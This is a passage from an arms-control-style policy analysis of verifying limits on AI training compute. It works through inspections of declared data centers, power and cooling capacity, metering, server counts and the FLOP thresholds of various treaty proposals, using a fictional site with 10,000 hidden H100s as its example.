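A day's notice of an inspection would do little to help a state hide a hall full of undeclared racks. The state could switch them off, but 9,000 GB200 chips fill 125 racks, each with power cables and coolant pipes, and moving them would take trucks that officials could stop. A sudden drop in the site's power use just after the announcement would also give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

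The voting rule is a bigger obstacle. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, and the first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on gathering their own intelligence as well, and the draft would give each of them everything the inspectorate learns. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, but according to Baker and colleagues, no state has ever used one.

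Routine access therefore matters more at a declared site. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared clusters, initially by inspectors with ongoing physical access to the chips. MIRI notes that the United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Two inspectors for each would mean 670 to 2,650 people. Round-the-clock coverage would require several times as many. The inspectorate would be large, but it would cost little compared with the chips, since 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million at the price Baker and colleagues use.

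### Locked rooms and military halls

The draft opens declared facilities to inspection, but its monitoring duties apply to clusters of chips. At an oversized site, the most important rooms may be those the state declares free of chips. A state could argue that an empty hall, a storeroom or a transformer building is outside the inspectors' authority. Negotiators could prevent that dispute by defining the facility to include everything behind the fence and anything else on the same power supply, and by giving inspectors the right to enter all of it.

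To check a site's capacity, inspectors mostly need to count racks, read nameplates and follow cables, none of which requires access to a model or its data. Companies would still object that inspectors might see how they build and cool their clusters, or learn which customers they serve. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips and where they are much less sensitive than information about what the chips run. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear bases, and that host-country escorts have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades.

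Military sites may be harder to inspect because, Scher and colleagues expect, armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, even those that have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow sensitive sites to use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access, but the inspectorate would still have to establish that the chips were not doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might see different rules for different sites as unfair.

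Arms-control negotiators call this kind of compromise managed access. The host may cover equipment, turn off screens or restrict the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Electrical ratings are useful because inspectors can read them outside the room. If the only power supply to a closed military hall can carry 500 kW, the hall can run at most about 240 GB200 chips. At half their top speed, those chips would need more than a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^25. That may be enough assurance under a limit of 10^25 or higher. Under MIRI's limit, inspectors would also need a meter on the supply or a look inside.

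Inspectors would have to be sure that they had found every cable into the hall and that the hall had no generator of its own. A host who refused to let them walk around the outside of the building would be going well beyond protecting what was inside.

### Tracking chips or tracking infrastructure

Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals shows how much attention chips get. The measures it lists for preventing states from acquiring uncontrolled resources include chip registries, factory inspections and export controls, but none covers transformers, switchgear or chillers.

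There are good reasons for this. Chips are specialized, and under the draft agreement new ones could be tracked from the factory because very few companies are involved in making the most advanced chips. ASML alone makes the machines that print them, TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory. Chillers are much less distinctive. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the types that cool a 1 MW data center are also used at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An agency that tracked every large chiller would spend most of its time on buildings with no AI chips.

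But chip tracking has to deal with the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Many of the 4.5 million chips in this gap belong to ordinary companies that an agency with legal powers could probably identify from sales records, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone is hiding that many. About a million might still be missing after such a search, and Koopmanschap and Barten use that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster could be that large only if one actor held nearly all the missing chips.

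The 15.7 million traced chips have known owners, but not necessarily known locations. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers facilities with only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, or some 3 million, so at least 12 million of the traced chips have no known site in that catalog. Most are presumably in ordinary data centers that the catalog wasn't meant to cover, but a company under a government's control could move some of them to an undeclared hall and remain their registered owner.

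Filling the 19 MW surplus in the earlier example would take about 9,000 GB200 chips, less than 1% of a million chips, so chip tracking would have to be extremely complete before inspectors could ignore a site's spare capacity. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would need about 100 MW of power and cooling.

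That need for power is the best argument for tracking infrastructure as well. Large numbers of hidden chips have to run somewhere, and a declared site with spare capacity would be a convenient place. Large transformers and chillers are hard to move and slow to replace, so inspectors could record them once and rely on the record for years. They would need to do this only at declared AI sites, so they would not have to track similar equipment in hospitals and supermarkets. Electricity use also helps inspectors find undeclared sites, but Scher and colleagues rate it as useful for this only at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. At a declared site, a meter on each hall can reveal much smaller clusters.

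Infrastructure checks would probably matter most in an agreement's early years. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so untraced chips would wear out or become obsolete. If inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, a state would find it steadily harder to fill an oversized hall with untraced ones. But old chips can still train models, and a state planning diversion would want to keep its untraced chips running as long as possible.

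## A worked inspection: 50,000 declared chips in a site built for more

This case is fictional. A state declares a data center with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and says it uses them only to answer users' requests. The site has sixteen identical halls. The declared chips fill ten of them, with 5,000 in each, and the state says the other six are empty and reserved for growth. Inspectors have 90 days of records. They don't know that another 10,000 H100s at the site are training a model.

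The H100 is no longer a new chip, but researchers have measured its power use unusually well.

### The load that the declaration implies

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s has a maximum rating of 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. With Epoch AI's 14% for equipment outside the servers, the declared load is:

50,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 = 72.7 MW of IT power

At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the facility power is 87 to 102 MW.

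Inspectors should check what a server's power rating covers before they use it. For servers with four H100s and two ordinary processors, Vercellino and colleagues put the maximum at 3.52 kW, or 0.88 kW per chip. That figure leaves out fans, memory and other parts. Using it in the same calculation gives only 50 MW for the declared site. The difference of more than 22 MW is larger than the power draw of the whole hidden cluster.

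Servers also draw less than their ratings. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered one eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). It drew 1.86 kW when idle and typically 7.92 kW while training a language model. Even a stress test that loaded every chip and processor at once reached only 8.48 kW, or 83% of the rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined these readings with public results from larger clusters and found that even heavy training averaged no more than 76% of the rating (*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, 2025).

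Ratings are still a reasonable basis for the equipment check, because operators often plan by them. Brookhaven, for example, supplies 70 kW to each rack of five servers, whose ratings add up to 51 kW. Inspectors need measured figures for the meter check.

### The equipment check

Inspectors find from nameplates and delivery records that the site's power and cooling equipment can support 120 MW of IT load with every unit running, or 100 MW with the spares in reserve. Reading nameplates on site avoids most of the error in satellite estimates.

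| | All units running | Spares in reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT power the equipment supports | 120 MW | 100 MW |
| Declared IT power | 72.7 MW | 72.7 MW |
| Surplus | 47.3 MW | 27.3 MW |
| H100s that would fit (at 1.45 kW each) | 32,600 | 18,800 |

The surplus is unremarkable, since many honest sites leave more of their capacity unused. But it was expensive. Epoch AI estimates that buildings, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 27.3 MW of firm surplus represents about $330 million. Somebody normally has to justify such a sum to a board, a lender or a ministry, and the paperwork should be older than the inspection. Each innocent reason would leave different records:

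- Growth: A chip order or budget with delivery dates for the empty halls would support this reason. It would look much weaker if the operator had canceled the order, or if the supplier had delivered chips that inspectors can't find.
- Newer chips: Replacing the 50,000 H100s with as many GB200s would raise the IT power to about 105 MW, which more than accounts for the firm surplus. GB200 racks need liquid cooling, so the plans should include it.
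- A future tenant: Inspectors can ask for the lease and then ask the tenant which chips it plans to bring.
- Spare units: Design drawings should mark the spares, and commissioning tests should show engineers switching units off. Spares can explain the 20 MW between the two capacities, but not the remaining 27 MW.
- A standard building: The operator's other sites should have the same drawings and equipment lists.

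These records can show why the site has room for more chips, but not why a hall that the state has declared empty would use electricity.

### The meter check

Suppose first that inspectors rely only on the chips' power ratings. The declared chips average 70% of their rated power and draw 50.9 MW, while the hidden chips average 90% and draw 13.1 MW. The total is 64 MW, which is what the declared chips alone would draw at 88% of their rating. If the state says that its service is busy and the chips run at 88%, its claim matches the total power draw, even though about 20% of the electricity goes to hidden training.

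Measured power draw changes this result. The declared chips fill 6,250 servers. If each server drew 8.48 kW, the maximum measured at Brookhaven, they would use 53 MW. Adding 9 MW for the network and other equipment at full rating brings the total to 62 MW. A 90-day average of 64 MW would therefore be more than the declared chips and this equipment could draw. Before accusing anyone, inspectors should run a few of the site's servers at full load and meter them, because other server models may draw more of their rated power than the one measured at Brookhaven.

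A less busy site would not give itself away so easily. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a small inference site with different shares of its servers busy. Applied to the 72.7 MW of declared chips, their results give:

| Servers busy, on average | Average IT load | Highest IT load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 19 MW | 33 MW |
| 40% | 28 MW | 58 MW |
| 60% | 39 MW | 58 MW |
| 80% | 48 MW | 58 MW |

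With 60% of the declared servers busy, the declared servers together draw an average of 38.5 MW, or 53% of their rating. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reached the same percentage in a simulation of 240 inference servers, using a day of real requests from Microsoft's cloud. The hidden chips, at a more realistic 76% of their rating, add 11 MW, for a total of 49.6 MW. The declared chips alone would draw that much with about 83% of the servers busy. That is physically possible, so inspectors can't tell from the energy total whether the state has a popular service or a hidden cluster.

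The less inspectors know about the declared work, the larger this uncertainty is. The declared chips would draw about 9 MW if every server were idle and 58 MW if every server were busy. If inspectors can't verify how busy the servers are, the uncertainty could be as much as 49 MW, which is more than the site's entire surplus.

A meter at the grid connection adds another uncertainty, because its reading includes cooling and electrical losses. Suppose it shows 67 MW. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the IT load could be from 48 to 56 MW. The 8 MW difference is enough to power about 7,000 hidden H100s.

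### Checking how busy the declared chips were

The obvious evidence is the operator's log of requests. Inspectors can estimate how much power the logged work should have used and compare the estimate with the meter reading. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the power model. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37% for training jobs, while their calibrated model was off by about 11%.

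*From Servers to Sites* tested a similar approach for inference. Its power model calculates how many requests each server is handling at a given moment, then predicts power draw. The typical error in total energy was below 5% for conventional language models and about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only part of the network. The power model had no information about which parts a request would use. At a load of about 50 MW, a 5% error is 2.5 MW and an 11% error is 5.5 MW.

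With an accurate log, an inspector could detect the hidden cluster using either model. The log would show 60% of the servers busy, which implies a power draw of 38.5 MW, but the IT meters would read 49.6 MW. An 11% error in the estimated draw is only about 4 MW, much less than the 11 MW gap.

But the log comes from the operator, who could add invented requests until the gap disappears. Inspectors would have to rerun a sample of the logged requests, as Baker and colleagues propose. In the European Union, they could also compare the operator's claims with the yearly IT energy figure that the European Commission already requires. An operator who understated energy use in one report and overstated work in another would have to explain the difference.

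Even an honest description of the work can leave its energy use uncertain. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the batch size, which is the number of images the server processed at once. Training took nearly 27 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches, but only about 5 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours with large ones. Inspectors therefore need to know how a job was run, including details such as batch size, as well as what the job was.

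At high load the problem is reversed, and two servers with identical power readings could be doing very different amounts of work. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a chatbot server came close to its maximum power at fewer than 100 requests a second, but its output kept growing at much higher request rates.

Hourly readings are more informative than a 90-day total. The busiest hour is the most useful, because the declared servers can't draw more than their maximum however many requests arrive. That maximum is 58 MW in the simulation and 62 MW based on the Brookhaven stress test. With the hidden cluster running, the site would reach about 69 MW. Inspectors don't need a log for this test, but it works only if nearly all the declared servers are busy at some point and the hidden chips are running at the same time.

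Power use in quiet hours can also help reveal the hidden cluster. Inspectors can plot each hour's power against the share of declared servers that were busy, then extend the line to zero. The power at that point should be what the declared servers draw when idle, about 9 MW by the figures of Vercellino and colleagues. The hidden cluster would raise the total to about 20 MW. The idle server at Brookhaven drew a larger share of its rating, which would imply about 13 MW here, so inspectors should measure idle power at the site itself. An honest operator might also run other work at night, such as processing documents in bulk, and would have to log it.

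Inspectors could also use a fast power meter to look for the regular swings in power draw that training causes, but this method is unproven when training is only a fifth of the load and the rest serves users.

### How much training the hidden load could do

Whether an error of 5 MW matters depends on the training limit. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform

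0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing a training limit by this figure gives the number of chips a hidden run would need. Among the published proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher et al. would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah et al. above 10^25, and Aguirre and Miotti et al. above 10^27.

| Run completed in 90 days | Chips needed | IT power at full rating | Who sets a ban at exactly this level | Errors that could hide it |
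| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 H100s | 0.5 MW | Scher and colleagues | A 5% error in predicted load (2.5 MW) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 H100s | 4.7 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues | An 11% error (5.5 MW) or an unknown PUE (8 MW) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 GB200s | 2.7 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues | The same errors, and nearly a 5% error |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 H100s | 47 MW | None of the four | Completely unverified use (up to 49 MW) |
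| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 H100s | 470 MW | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | None, because the site couldn't hold the chips |

If the hidden H100s drew 76% of their rated power, they would add less to the meter reading than the table shows, about 0.4 MW for the smallest run, 3.6 MW for the next and 36 MW for the 10^26 FLOP run.

Under a limit of 10^27, inspectors could almost stop after the equipment check. Even if all 32,600 chips that fit into the surplus trained without interruption, they would need about two and a half years to reach it. Under a limit of 10^24, power readings for the whole site are nearly useless, because a change of one percentage point in the share of busy servers changes the declared load by about half a megawatt, more than a hidden run of that size would draw. The 10,000 hidden chips in the example would reach 10^24 in three days and 10^25 in about a month, but would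 need almost ten months for 10^26.

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can halve these chip counts, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses them. If a run again achieved 40% of the top speed, 10^26 FLOP would take about 16,300 H100s, few enough for the site to run without using its spare cooling and power units. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, frontier training doesn't use sparsity. An inspector who copied the data sheet's figure would credit each chip with four times the 16-bit speed in the table.

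Newer chips make the inspector's task harder. A 10^25 run needs 43% less power on GB200s than on H100s, and the GB200s would fill 18 racks, while the H100s would need about 81 at five servers per rack.

Two proposals also limit how fast chips may compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^19 operations a second and Aguirre at 10^20. If such a limit applied to a whole site, the 50,000 declared H100s would far exceed the lower one. Computing in 8-bit numbers, they would reach 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the higher limit, and the hidden chips would push the site over it. Inspectors could enforce such a limit by counting chips, without knowing what the chips had computed, but the agreement would have to specify the number format because a chip's speed depends on it.

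### Sub-meters

Metering parts of the site separately removes some of the errors. ENERGY STAR's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2011) recommends measuring IT energy where power leaves the distribution units that feed the racks, or at least where it leaves the UPS. Metering at either point excludes cooling, so inspectors don't have to guess the PUE.

Many operators already have such meters for their own purposes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) described using hundreds of them in a building that was to start with 7 MW of IT load. At the same density, the fictional site would have thousands. Inspectors could begin with far fewer, perhaps one on each power supply to each of the sixteen halls. Baker and colleagues point out that finer metering reduces the error, because inspectors have less power use by other equipment to subtract when working out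 the chips' own use.

The chips' built-in power sensors are a poor substitute. Vercellino and colleagues report that Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of about 5%. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the H100's sensor samples power for only 25% of the running time, so it can miss large changes in the other 75%. The sensor's readings also pass through software that the operator controls.

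Good electricity meters are accurate to within 0.1 to 0.5%. At 0.2%, the error on a 50 MW load is 0.1 MW, about as much power as 90 hidden H100s would use. But this assumes the meters are installed honestly, and the International Electrotechnical Commission's accuracy standard for such meters (IEC, 2020) doesn't cover protection against tampering. Inspectors would therefore need seals and cameras, and the operator would want assurance that the meters collect only power data. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site under the operator's supervision, and that the operator open a random sample of them.

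How easily inspectors could detect the 10,000 chips from the hall meters depends on where the chips are. If they were in two of the six supposedly empty halls, they would draw about 5.5 MW per hall, where inspectors expect little more than lighting. Inspectors could notice that without a power model or request log. If the chips were spread evenly over the ten declared halls, they would add 1.1 MW to each hall's 3.9 MW. All ten halls would then look equally busy, so comparing them would not expose the extra chips.

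### Counting servers and surveying rooms

Inspectors could settle the second possibility by counting the servers in each declared hall, where they would find 750 instead of the expected 625. They would need to count servers rather than racks. At Brookhaven, Latif and colleagues concluded that the existing power supply could support another eight-chip server. If the fictional site used the same racks, adding a sixth server to each of its 1,250 declared racks would account for all 10,000 hidden chips without changing the number of racks.

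At one minute per server, ten inspectors could count 6,250 servers in about ten and a half hours. They would also have to open some, since a server could contain newer and faster chips than the declaration lists. If 5% of the servers had the wrong chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras after the count to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. The cameras would also record new servers arriving.

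Inspectors then have to follow each large cable and coolant pipe to its end to establish that they have seen every room with a power supply. The 10,000 chips would fill 250 racks of five servers and release about 11 MW of heat. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10°C would require a flow of about 260 liters a second, which would be hard to explain if the pipes led to a supposed storeroom.

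The meters can help inspectors find a missed cable, because the hall meters, the cooling meters and the known electrical losses should add up to the reading at the grid connection. If both sides are accurate to 0.2% of 67 MW, they could disagree by about 0.27 MW, enough to power roughly 240 H100s. Those chips would perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, just below the lowest proposed ban. Losses in transformers and UPS units would add to the error unless inspectors metered the power before and after each unit. A generator or a second grid connection that bypassed the main meter would not appear in this balance, so the survey would have to find it.

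The residual shrinks unevenly as inspectors add these checks:

| Checks completed | Largest hidden cluster still possible |
| --- | --- |
| Equipment ratings | 32,600 H100s |
| Plus a site meter, with the declared work unverified | 32,600 H100s |
| Plus IT meters and verified work, with an 11% error | About 4,900 H100s |
| The same, with a 5% error | About 2,200 H100s |
| Plus a server count and a balance of all meters | About 240 H100s, on a cable that inspectors missed |
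| Plus a complete room survey | None, if inspectors found every room and power source |

The site meter alone doesn't reduce the residual, because if the declared chips were nearly idle, a load of 49.6 MW would leave enough power for every chip the surplus could hold. The largest reductions come from verifying the declared work and counting the servers. Counting is probably the better place to start, because it needs neither the operator's logs nor new technology.

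### When the count is correct

Even if inspectors had found exactly 50,000 chips, six empty halls and no unexplained cables, the operator could still use the declared chips for forbidden training. Over 90 days, those chips provide 108 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.65% of the total, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 6.5%.

Scher and Thiergart propose that a data center keep a register of its chips' activities and use it to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. A meter on each server can confirm the hours the operator lists as idle, but inspectors would have to rerun samples of the work to confirm that the other hours went to inference. They would need to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about a third under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

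These percentages apply to one site over 90 days, and a longer run would need fewer chips at a time. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. Ten sites with 325 unexplained H100s each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if they could train efficiently over the links between them.
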